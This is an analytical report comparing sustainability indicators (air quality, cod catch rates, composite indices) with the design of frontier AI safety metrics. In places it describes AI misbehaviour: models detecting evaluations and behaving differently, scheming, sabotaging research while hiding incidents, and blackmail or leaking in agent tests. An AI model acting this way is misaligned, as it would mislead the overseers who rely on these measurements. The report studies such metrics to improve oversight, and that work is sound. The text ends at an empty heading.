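# What sustainability indicators can teach the design of frontier AI safety metrics

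## What an indicator is and what AI regulators need from one

A sustainability indicator is a measured quantity that stands for something nobody can observe directly, such as the health of a river or the harm air pollution does to people. Governments began building sets of indicators in earnest after 1992 and now use them to follow trends, compare countries, write laws and judge companies. Regulators of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, want numbers for similar purposes. They need to know how dangerous a model could be, how well its developer has contained the danger, and when to step in.

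No instrument directly measures an AI system's capability or risk. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the problem to psychology, where researchers infer intelligence or personality from answers to test items. AI evaluators infer capability or risk from test scores, usage logs and samples of output, and the field has no agreed scales for comparing different groups' findings. Environmental scientists faced a similar problem decades earlier, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

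### One number for dirty air

Suppose a city wants to know how much illness and death its air pollution causes. It cannot count the cases, because a heart attack caused by pollution looks like any other on a death certificate. But a monitor can weigh the fine particles in a cubic metre of air. These particles, called PM2.5, are 2.5 micrometres across or less. According to Swiss TPH, a Swiss public-health institute, they reach deep into the lungs and can enter the bloodstream. The city therefore reports their average weight per cubic metre over a year and treats it as a sign of harm.

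The weight is a proxy, an observable quantity that an indicator uses in place of the thing of interest. WHO's *Ambient (outdoor) air pollution* (2024) calls particulate matter "a common proxy indicator for air pollution". The OECD defines an indicator as a value whose significance extends beyond the property measured. How much of that extra significance a value deserves depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it captures the concept it is named after. The weight of fine particles has fairly good construct validity, because strong evidence links them to disease. It is still a rough proxy, because weighing does not distinguish sea salt from soot, and WHO considers the evidence insufficient to set separate guideline levels for soot.

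Even estimates of deaths from air pollution depend on the proxy. The Health Effects Institute's *State of Global Air 2025* (2025) attributes 4.9 million deaths in 2023 to outdoor PM2.5. Researchers calculate such figures by combining estimates of how much PM2.5 people breathe in with studies of how risk rises with the dose.

A composite index goes a step further and merges several indicators into one score. The builder first has to put micrograms, percentages and tonnes on a common range, a step known as normalisation. One simple method is

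score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value),

which gives the worst performer 0 and the best performer 1. The builder then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. Take an index with two equally weighted parts, air and water. A city with 0.2 for air and 1.0 for water ends up with 0.6, and so does a city with 0.6 for both. Compensability is the extent to which a good result can offset a bad one in this way. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) lists the danger plainly: a composite can disguise serious failings in some dimensions.

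This report often refers to two composites. The Environmental Performance Index (EPI) ranks countries on environmental results. Yale and Columbia researchers publish it every two years, and its ranks are sensitive to the method used. An ESG rating, sold mainly to investors, scores a company's environmental, social and governance conduct.

### Where on the causal chain a number sits

Indicators of the same problem can measure different stages of its development. The usual way to sort them in Europe is the DPSIR scheme, short for driving forces, pressures, state, impact and response. *Frameworks for environmental assessment and indicators at the EEA* recounts that the Dutch institute RIVM supplied the scheme's analytical basis in a 1995 report for the European Environment Agency. Smeets and Weterings (1999) set out the version most people cite in *Environmental indicators*.

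For fine particles, the number of cars on the road is a driving force, the tonnes of particles from their exhausts are a pressure, the concentration in the air is the state, and the resulting deaths are the impact. The share of cars with catalytic converters measures the response. Emission factors are used to estimate tonnes from the number of cars, dispersion models to estimate concentrations from tonnes, and dose-response studies to estimate deaths from concentrations. If any of these is wrong, even an accurate measurement earlier in the chain gives a false estimate of the harm.

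In 1997, Smeets and Weterings reviewed European state-of-the-environment reports and found that indicators of driving forces, pressures and states were the most common, while impact indicators covered only a few issues. People had mostly counted what was easy to count, which tends to be only indirectly related to the harm.

### From Rio to the Sustainable Development Goals

The modern effort to develop sustainability indicators dates from the 1992 United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro. *Agenda 21, Chapter 40*, part of the conference's action plan, said that gross national product and measurements of single pollution flows did not adequately indicate sustainability, and called for indicators that would. In 1995 the UN's Commission on Sustainable Development approved a work programme to develop them.

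The United Nations' *Indicators of Sustainable Development* (2007) reports that UN bodies and other organisations then agreed on 134 indicators, which 22 countries volunteered to test between 1996 and 1999. Most found the set too large to manage, so the UN cut it to 58 in 2001. The 2007 revision had 96, with a core of 50, and by then many countries had drawn up their own sets. Some subjects remained hard to measure. Fifteen years after Rio, the UN still described its governance indicators as largely undeveloped and had only two, on bribery and homicide.

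Rankings began around 2000, when Yale and Columbia researchers piloted the Environmental Sustainability Index, the forerunner of the EPI. In 2015 governments adopted the 17 Sustainable Development Goals, and in 2017 the UN General Assembly approved a framework of some 230 indicators to track them. The framework covers fine particles twice. UNEP, the UN's environment programme, pairs the indicator for their level in cities, which measures a state, with one for deaths from air pollution, which measures an impact.

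As the numbers gained influence, two older warnings became relevant. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means, more broadly, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for changing it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in 1976 from the evaluation of social programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society bases decisions on a quantitative indicator, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more the indicator distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. For example, a city that moves its air monitor into a park makes the reading misleading, but if it spends its clean-air budget on washing the street beside the monitor, it also makes its air policy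 worse.

### Six families of AI metric

AI safety metrics fall into six rough families. The last column places each family on the DPSIR chain, but only by analogy, since the scheme was not designed for AI.

| Family | What it measures | Current example | Nearest DPSIR link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations spent on training a model | The EU AI Act's line at 10^25 operations | Driving force |
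| Dangerous capability | What a model can do at its best | Tests of whether a model can carry out AI research by itself | Pressure |
| Behavioural tendency | What a model does when several courses are open to it | Tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its overseers would reject | State |
| Strength of safeguards | How hard it is to get round a model's protections | Share of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat refusals) that a model turns down | Response |
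| Company practice | What a developer does and discloses about safety | The AI Safety Index | Response |
| Incidents | Harm, or a near miss, that has already happened | Reports of critical safety incidents under California's frontier AI law | Impact |

Compute is the easiest to count, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is a weak guide to what the finished model will do. Capability testing is a better guide. Much of it relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks or prompts on which evaluators score models. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. An alternative is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

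Tendencies are harder to measure than capabilities because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness. The leading companies are working on evaluations of both capabilities and tendencies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with solid evaluations of autonomous research and of scheming.

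That index is the example for company practice, and it is a full composite. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, groups its measures into domains and combines them into one grade per company. The December edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), had 35 indicators in six domains. In July 2026 Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The domains run from current harms to information sharing, so the grade mixes different links of the causal chain, which the OECD's rules for environmental indices forbid. A more basic limit of every scorecard of this kind is how little outsiders can see of a company's internal practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) reviewed several scorecards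 and found this problem in all of them.

### Four uses, four standards of evidence

According to OECD guidance, whether a set of indicators is appropriate "depends on its use". An AI regulator has at least four uses for an indicator, and evidence good enough for one may be useless for another.

The least demanding use of an indicator is watching a trend. A particle monitor that reads 10 per cent too high every year still shows whether the air is improving, because the error is constant. An AI evaluator who wants a trend therefore has to keep the tasks, the scoring and the effort put into prompting the same from one model to the next.

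Comparing companies is harder, because errors that differ between them no longer cancel out. To be compared, two cities need the same type of monitor in the same sort of place. *Position* (2026), which argues for international technical standards in AI governance, describes an equivalent for energy use, in which developers report consumption under a common setting that fixes the task, the hardware and the measurement protocol. A fair comparison of dangerous capabilities would need to fix at least these conditions, as well as which tools the model may use and how long the testers try.

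When a regulator uses an indicator to check compliance, somebody may lose money or market access over the result and will dispute it. An outsider therefore has to be able to repeat the measurement, and its error has to be small compared with the distance from the legal limit. There must also be a legal limit. In 2021 WHO lowered its recommended ceiling for annual mean PM2.5 from 10 to 5 micrograms per cubic metre, but ISGlobal's *What are the WHO guidelines* points out that this ceiling is not legally binding. Even when a limit is binding, a company can comply with it and still be unsafe. Smeets and Weterings noted that policy targets rarely reflect what sustainability requires, because governments negotiate them.

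The fourth use is to trigger an action. From here on, "threshold" means a value of an indicator at which a stated action becomes required. Many AI developers have written thresholds into a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. The required action is easy to leave out. In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that xAI's framework had quantitative thresholds but did not specify how crossing one would lead to any mitigation.

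A trigger also has to come in time, which makes it harder to demand proof first. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best early, when the least is known. If the comparison holds, a regulator may have to act on weaker evidence than it would accept for a finding of non-compliance. That seems tolerable when the first action is mild and reversible, such as another round of tests, but it would be much harder to defend for a ban.

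### What others have borrowed, and a test for borrowing

Several papers have already applied ideas from environmental measurement to AI, and some focus on disclosure. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue that standardised disclosures would let insurers, auditors, buyers and investors put a price on AI risk. One of their precedents is commercial property in disaster-prone areas, where insurers raised premiums and owners responded by installing new roofs. The precedent is encouraging, but it makes their case look stronger than it is, because insurers have long records of storm damage to price from and no comparable records for frontier AI. *Integrating ESG and AI* (2024) proposes including AI risk in companies' ESG assessments, but acknowledges that ESG measurement lacks standard guidelines.

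Kolt and colleagues draw on adaptive management, a tradition in climate and environmental policy of changing rules as monitoring brings in new information. They find that the main AI governance frameworks allow for amendment but do not specify what information should prompt it.

Other works on AI safety borrow warnings from sustainability. *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, models its title on greenwashing, which means misleading people into thinking a product is good for the environment. *Certified Safe* (2024), *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) and Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) use the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent, in which cars detected the laboratory test and ran cleaner during it.

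An analogy of this sort can be vivid and still mislead, so this report applies a lesson to AI only if the cause that produced it is also present there. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, reasons this way about the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which synthesises climate research for governments. The participants saw the appeal of an AI counterpart, but noted that the IPCC works by consensus, that this exposes it to governments with an interest in cautious estimates, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. Frontier developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to play down their own systems' risks, so the same warning applies to AI.

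The UN cut its set of sustainability indicators from 134 to 58 after countries that tested the set reported trouble with staffing and with coordination between ministries. A frontier AI developer with a large budget and automated tests has much less of that trouble, but a small regulator that must read the results may have all of it. For AI, the UN's experience therefore bears on how much a regulator should ask to see, and hardly at all on how much a developer should measure.

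## Choosing a proxy for something that cannot be measured directly

Each indicator a regulator collects has to change when the thing it stands for changes. The best-known failure to do so comes from fishing. Fisheries scientists have since measured how common such failures are, and their method helps judge the tests that AI developers now use.

### How the cod ran out while the fishing stayed good

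Nobody can count the cod in the sea, so scientists have long inferred their numbers partly from catch per unit effort (CPUE), the amount of fish a boat catches for each hour or day it spends fishing. If fish become half as common, a boat should catch half as many in a day. Skippers log their catches anyway, so the figure takes little extra work to obtain.

Off Newfoundland and Labrador, trawlers' catch rates stayed high during the 1980s while the stock of northern cod shrank. Canada closed the fishery in July 1992. The decline did show up in surveys by research vessels, which tow their nets at preselected spots whether or not the crew expects fish there. According to *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, the share of research hauls under 100 kg rose from 76% in 1981 to 97% in 1992, while hauls of 100 to 500 kg fell from 22% to 2%. But hauls above 500 kg stayed at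 about 1.5% until 1992, when they dropped to zero. The proposed explanation is that the cod kept forming a small, steady number of dense shoals, which fish from the surrounding waters joined as the stock shrank. Skippers look for dense shoals, so their catch rates stayed high as long as they could find some.

A rival account, *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)* (2000), argues that many of the fish moved south in the early 1990s. About 450,000 tonnes appeared there, at four times the density of the 1980s. Every index in the south rose, including those from scientific surveys, while the stock as a whole declined. The two studies disagree about whether the cod moved, but in both the fish were concentrated in a few places, and anyone who measured only those places got reassuring results.

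The usual formula for the relation is

CPUE = q × N^b

where N is the number of fish, q is a constant for how easily the gear catches them, and b sets the shape of the curve. If b is 1, the catch rate falls in step with the stock. If b is below 1, it falls more slowly, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. Take b = 0.3 and remove 90% of the fish. The catch rate drops to 0.1^0.3 of its old level, which is about 0.5, so a stock that has almost gone still yields half the old catch. The early warning is weak as well. By the time the catch rate has slipped by 10%, the stock has already lost 30%.

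Most real fisheries are less extreme than that. *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?* (Harley, Myers and Dunn, 2001) compared 297 series of catch rates with research surveys of the same stocks. The average b was between 0.64 and 0.75 in the three groups of fish examined, and simulations suggested these estimates were about 10% too high. With b = 0.7, losing 90% of the fish cuts the catch rate by 80%, which is hard to miss. Cod were the least hyperstable of the three groups, so the Newfoundland collapse probably had more to do with how that stock gathered and how that fleet searched than with cod in general. Catch rates are also noisy. Even for flatfish, which had the most precise series, the typical random error was around 42% of the value, enough to hide a moderate decline for years.

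Sport fishing shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Science Friday*, from the anglers' conservation group Wild Steelheaders, reports that catch rates fell more slowly than fish numbers in all fourteen British Columbia steelhead streams that researchers studied with data from 1972 to 2019. Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Study Looks At ‘Hyperstability’ Where Recreational Fishing Catch Rates High* describes an experiment that varied the number of bass in a lake between 25 and more than 350. Each week, three anglers fished the shallows that bass prefer, and they kept catching plenty until few fish remained.

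Harley and his co-authors could not have estimated b from catch data alone. They also needed data from research vessels, which had measured the same stocks in another way, with different errors. Psychologists call this kind of check a test of convergent validity, which means that separate measures of the same thing agree. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies it to AI. Discriminant validity, a related idea, means that a measure agrees less closely with measures of something else.

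### What reviewers found in AI benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, studied how often the makers of AI benchmarks attempt such checks. They filtered 46,114 papers from six leading conferences using keywords and a language model, then gave the remaining papers to 29 expert reviewers, who examined 445 benchmarks in detail.

About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks often had contested definitions because they are meant to measure qualities, such as harmlessness, that people define in many ways. Fewer than 10% of all the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) had any evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Fisheries scientists know that their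 catch rates are noisy, but nobody has published the size of the error for most AI benchmarks.

The choice of test items can unintentionally narrow what a benchmark measures. In one of the review's examples, some benchmarks borrow questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score is weak evidence of skill at harder arithmetic.

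When two reviewers coded the same paper for the review, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review, which probably include many of the dangerous-capability tests that a frontier regulator would care about most.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 (81%) test for risks the designers already knew about, and only two look for failures nobody had foreseen. The main result of 166 (79%) is a simple pass or failure rate. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm, and 14 of those justify their scale. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat the exact counts as indications of a trend.

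Their central argument is that a safety score is a proxy of a proxy. The designer first turns an abstract idea, such as "does not help criminals", into a set of prompts. A scorer then turns the model's answers into a number, usually the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, also from 2026, notes that recent work now counts helpfulness as part of a safe answer, for instance when a model explains why it cannot do what the user wants. Both steps can weaken the link between the score and actual harm. If a model's toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, its users do not necessarily experience half as much harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to the harm they experience.

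Yu and colleagues propose a partial repair, which is to weight each failure rate by how often people make that kind of request:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those for hateful content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and hateful requests 0.14%. Multiplying each share by the fraction of test requests the model did not refuse gives about one unrefused request in 91,000 queries for self-harm and one in 15,000 for hate, a sixfold difference despite the similar refusal rates.

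The number of users matters too. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a "good" response 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet they estimated the potential harm from the OpenAI model to be about 14 times that from Anthropic's, mainly because they assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

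This moves the measurement closer to harm, like multiplying a pollutant's concentration by the number of people who breathe it. It suits common harms better than catastrophic ones. A request for help with a biological weapon may be too rare to show up in any sample of conversations, and a single success could cause more harm than all the other conversations combined.

### When a safety score mostly follows capability

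A benchmark can also fail by reliably measuring the wrong thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mainly measured how capable a model was. If so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher "safety" score as progress on safety.

They tested the idea on 26 chat models. First they collected the models' scores on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. In symbols,

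capability score of model i = (B · PC1)_i

where B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row per model, and PC1 is the list of weights. This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the models. Finally they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of +1 means that more capable models always score as safer, and −1 means that they always score as less safe.

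| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | +0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | +0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation of the kind people prefer | +0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | +0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite the jailbreak | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
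| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that, by that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability.

The scoring formula alone can change how closely a calibration metric tracks accuracy. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Two common measures of this are the Brier score, which had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the root-mean-square calibration error, which had a correlation of only 0.20. This is because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a second term that shrinks as the model gets more answers right, so an accurate model does well on it even if its confidence is poorly judged.

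A benchmark whose scores correlate highly with capability can still be useful. If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that scale will not solve. A low correlation is not enough to make a benchmark good, since random numbers would have one too. Scores on the weapons test get worse as models improve, so no developer could use it to present a more capable model as a safer one. Yet in this set of models, those scores tracked capability even more closely than ETHICS scores did, so the test added little that a general test of ability would not have revealed.

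Later work supports the worry for some scores but not others. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. They measured capability with two exams, one of general knowledge and one of graduate-level science. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on simulated retail tasks, +0.08 with jailbreak resistance, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added newer models, up to 41 in all, the last two correlations became +0.34 and −0.16, though both changes could be due to chance.

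One of the four, R-Judge, asks a model to spot unsafe behaviour in records of what other agents did. Its correlation with the general-knowledge exam also depended on the scoring formula. A score that averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at +0.71 with the exam, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly passed correlated at only +0.16. R-Judge's official score, F1, is also flawed because it rewards a program that always answers "unsafe". Such a program scores 2p/(1 + p), where p is the fraction of records that are unsafe. For R-Judge p is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, which is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models that gave usable answers.

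Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Two of the benchmarks appeared to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18. This is a reason to be wary of the moderate correlations in the 2024 study, though hardly of those above 0.8.

Safety seems to be partly separate from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on AI agents, finds that the two only partly improve together, and that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable than their general progress would predict. A safety benchmark that tracks capability too closely would miss that gain.

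### Fourteen metrics for automated AI research

Designers of new metrics can look for gaps before the metrics become official. A useful test case is the automation of AI research, which could speed up progress and make it harder for people to follow what their systems are doing. Most existing data on this automation are capability scores. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics to cover what those scores leave out.

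They want to know how much of the research is done by AI, how fast AI is progressing, and whether human oversight is keeping up. For the last, they define an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. More automation can widen the gap by producing more code than people can review, or narrow it by giving them better review tools.

Chan and colleagues do not use the DPSIR scheme, so the placement below is an interpretation. In it, the harm is AI research that goes wrong because people have lost control of it. Several metrics would fit in more than one row. The last column gives the proposers' estimates of feasibility.

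| DPSIR link | Metrics | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Driving force | Distribution of computing power; computing's share of research spending; gains in computing efficiency | Moderate to high |
| Pressure | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons with humans and mixed teams; staff surveys; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; researcher headcount; lists of what AI may do without approval | Mostly moderate to high, but low to moderate for high-stakes decisions |
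| State | Misalignment tests; defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | High for the tests, low to moderate for defects |
| Impact | Incidents in which AI subverts real research | Low to moderate |
| Response | Planted sabotage, to see whether oversight catches it; time researchers spend on oversight | Low to moderate for sabotage, moderate for time |

Nine of the 14 are in the first two rows and one is in the impact row. Smeets and Weterings found a similar imbalance in European environmental reports. Spending and computing power are already in the company's accounts, but someone has to define a subversion incident and build a system to detect it. The state row looks better covered than it is, because the misalignment tests are easy to run but may understate the problem if a model recognises them as tests.

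Some of these metrics could also behave like the cod catch. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might automate almost every research task while one human task still holds up progress. They add that automating this last task could greatly speed up progress but barely change the metrics. Suppose a project consists of 100 equally long tasks, done one after another, and AI instantly finishes the tasks it takes over. If AI automates 90 tasks, the project runs ten times as fast as it did with no automation. If AI automates 99, a 10% increase in the share of tasks automated, the project runs a hundred times as fast.

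Incident counts have a different weakness, which is that a company sees only the incidents it detects, and more capable systems may be better at hiding them. If real incidents rise from 100 to 300 while the detection rate falls from 60% to 20%, the company records 60 both times. To estimate its detection rate, the company could instruct a model to attempt sabotage and measure how often it is caught, then divide the incident count by that rate. Fisheries biologists do something similar when they release tagged fish and count how many the boats bring back. The correction would be rough, because a model told to attempt sabotage may be easier to catch than one that acts unprompted.

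### Tonnes of fish and units of misalignment

Two causes of the cod failure are clearly present in AI. People rely on data that are cheap to collect, and they look mostly where they already know what they will find. Four out of five safety benchmarks test for known risks, just as trawlers went to the dense shoals. A developer could reduce every failure these benchmarks measure while other failures grew unnoticed.

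The comparison is weaker for correcting the error. The scientists who argued over whether the cod had moved south agreed on what a tonne of cod was, and they could test their claims against physical evidence. Those who believed the cod had moved reported that fish caught in the south had the characteristics of northern cod. Air pollution also has an agreed unit, and studies link the dose to the number of deaths.

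AI safety has no agreed unit for misalignment. Yu and colleagues contrast safety scores with temperature scales, which are comparable because physical reference points, such as the freezing point of water, anchor them. Only 38% of the benchmarks they reviewed tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Without an anchor, it is hard even to estimate something like b, because nobody has a trusted second measurement to compare with the first. Wang and colleagues faced this difficulty with the blackmail and leaking test they used. The test's two halves agreed only moderately with each other (0.70). After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no clear association between the test and any of the three agent-safety scores they compared with it, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

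Some AI risks are less vague. A tester can define a bounded hazard, such as help with one specified attack, by fixing the task, the tools, the time allowed and what counts as success. The tester can then measure the share of attempts that succeed and compare people who have the model with people who do not. Air-quality law similarly sets limits for particular pollutants rather than for "clean air" as a whole.

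Some evidence suggests that narrower definitions help. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks to carry out, with a test of whether jailbreaks get models to answer harmful questions. Across 19 models, the agreement between the two tests was +0.72 after adjusting for capability. The plausible range is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests use graders from the same company. But this was the strongest agreement between any two safety measures in that part of the study, and the tests used different prompts and scoring rules.

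A proxy can be bad even when the hazard is tightly defined. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can get a good score by refusing or by being incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with the second-lowest result on the science exam, had the safest score of the 18 models in the main comparison. A regulator would need to see refusals and failures separately, because the next model may be capable enough to complete the harmful tasks it attempts.

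Bounded hazards are therefore a better place to start legal requirements than misalignment, provided the test records why an attempt failed. For misalignment, current scores can at most be used to track a trend, and even that requires several different tests, because the score on a single test could stay level for the same reason the cod catch did.

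## Combining many measures into one score

A regulator who runs several tests gets several numbers, but ministers and journalists usually want one. The standard guide to combining them into a composite index is the OECD handbook, prepared with the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC). The handbook compares a composite index to a mathematical model and describes building an index as more a craft than a science. Two competent builders can therefore start from the same data and publish different rankings.

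### From raw data to a rank

The handbook divides the work into ten steps. The builder defines the concept, selects indicators, fills gaps in the data and checks which indicators move together. The builder then normalises the indicators, weights and aggregates them (a single step), and tests how much the result depends on the earlier choices. Finally, the builder traces the score back to its components, compares it with other published measures and decides how to present it.

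The usual way to normalise is min-max scaling, which places each value between the worst and the best in the data. Builders often use a scale from 0 to 100 and set the lower and upper limits themselves instead of taking them from the data.

Other ways to put measures on a common scale each lose some information. Replacing values with ranks removes the influence of extreme cases, but a country that halves its pollution without overtaking anyone gets no credit. The 2008 edition of the EPI scored countries by their distance to a policy target, from 0 for the worst country to 100 for any country that met the target, with no extra credit for doing better.

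Next the builder gives each indicator a weight. Most composites weight all indicators equally, which is also a value judgement, even though it looks neutral. If two indicators measure nearly the same thing, equal weights count that thing twice. The handbook applies several weighting methods to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights but second with weights that experts derived by comparing the indicators in pairs, because the experts gave more weight to technology exports and university enrolment.

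To aggregate, the builder usually takes one of two means. With scores s1 to sn, and weights w1 to wn that add up to 1, they are

arithmetic mean = w1 × s1 + w2 × s2 + … + wn × sn

geometric mean = s1^w1 × s2^w2 × … × sn^wn

The handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators with one that scores 6 on all four. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 6 for both countries, but the geometric mean is 6 for the balanced country and 2.14 for the other.

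The choice of mean also changes how much a government gains by improving. If the unbalanced country raises one of its 1s to a 2, its geometric mean rises 19%, while the balanced country gains only 4% from the same one-point rise. Under the arithmetic mean both gain a quarter of a point, so neither has a particular reason to work on its weakest area.

### Weights as exchange rates

In both of these means, a weight is an exchange rate that sets how much of one thing makes up for the loss of another, though people tend to read it as a statement of importance. Suppose an index gives half its weight to fine particles, with limits of 45 and 5 micrograms per cubic metre, and half to the share of households with safe sanitation, with limits of 0 and 100%. Removing one microgram of particles adds 1.25 points to the index, and connecting another 1% of households adds 0.5. The builder has therefore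 valued one microgram at 2.5 percentage points of sanitation, probably without noticing.

In an arithmetic mean, the gain on one measure needed to offset a one-point loss on another is always the same, but in a geometric mean, the gain needed to offset a loss on a weak score grows as that score falls. *Step 6*, a JRC training course (Domínguez-Torreiro and Caperna, 2019), gives the example of a country that scores 10 for food, 8.6 for drinking water and 1.4 for sanitation. If the country gains a point for water and loses one for sanitation, its arithmetic mean stays at 6.7, but its geometric mean falls from 4.9 to 3.4.

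Environmental economists have a similar debate about whether other forms of wealth can replace lost natural resources. Under weak sustainability, a country may run down its forests and fisheries if it builds up enough machinery, knowledge or other wealth to replace them. Under strong sustainability, some natural assets, such as the ozone layer, cannot be replaced this way. An arithmetic mean fits the weak view. A geometric mean fits the strong view only partly, because a high enough score elsewhere can still make up for any low score above zero. The OECD handbook therefore advises against both means when the builder of an index believes that economic gains cannot compensate for environmental loss.

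One alternative is to count the indicators on which each country beats each of the others, ignoring by how much. But the resulting order can depend on which countries are included. In a JRC example, four countries earn points for their rank on each of seven indicators and finish in the order A, B, C, D. Removing D reverses the order of the other three to C, B, A. If an AI safety index worked like this, dropping the lowest-ranked company could change which one came first.

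Whether one good result should offset a bad one depends on how the harm comes about. An arithmetic mean assumes that the parts add up. The handbook gives a counterexample from acid pollution, where several gases together do much more damage to plants than the sum of their separate effects. In AI misuse, too, the parts seem closer to multiplying than adding. If a model can help with half of the attacks people try, and its safeguards fail one time in ten, about 5% of attempts succeed. Cutting the failure rate to one in a hundred more than offsets a doubling of the model's ability, so in this case a strong safeguard does compensate for a dangerous capability. A good whistleblowing policy seems much less able to compensate for a missing safeguard.

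### When a mean survives a change of units

The choice of mean is partly a mathematical matter. For example, city A might have 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air and 4 milligrams of nitrate per litre of water, while city B has 6 and 7. Averaging these numbers gives 7 for A and 6.5 for B, so A looks dirtier. If nitrate is measured in micrograms instead, the averages become 2,005 and 3,503, and B looks dirtier, although nothing has changed in either city. The geometric means are 6.3 and 6.5 before the change of units and 200 and 205 after it, so B looks dirtier both times.

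Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which formulas produce an index whose ranking stays the same under every change of scale that the data allow. They call such an index meaningful. For quantities with a true zero and unrelated units, such as tonnes and micrograms, only a geometric mean qualifies, given a few basic requirements. An arithmetic mean is meaningful if all the variables share a unit and a zero point. If each variable has its own arbitrary unit and zero, as temperature in Celsius does, no mean works, and the only consistent ranking is by one variable alone.

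Min-max scaling puts every measure on a common range, so the combined score no longer depends on an arbitrary choice of units. It depends instead on the limits chosen for each measure, which are also arbitrary.

Scaling also creates a problem for the geometric mean, which requires every score to be above zero. A single zero makes the mean zero, however good the other scores are and however small its weight. With negative scores, the mean may be undefined. Min-max scaling gives the worst performer a zero whenever the lower limit is the worst value in the data. Starting the scale at 1 avoids this, but the choice of minimum then affects the result.

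### How far countries move in the EPI

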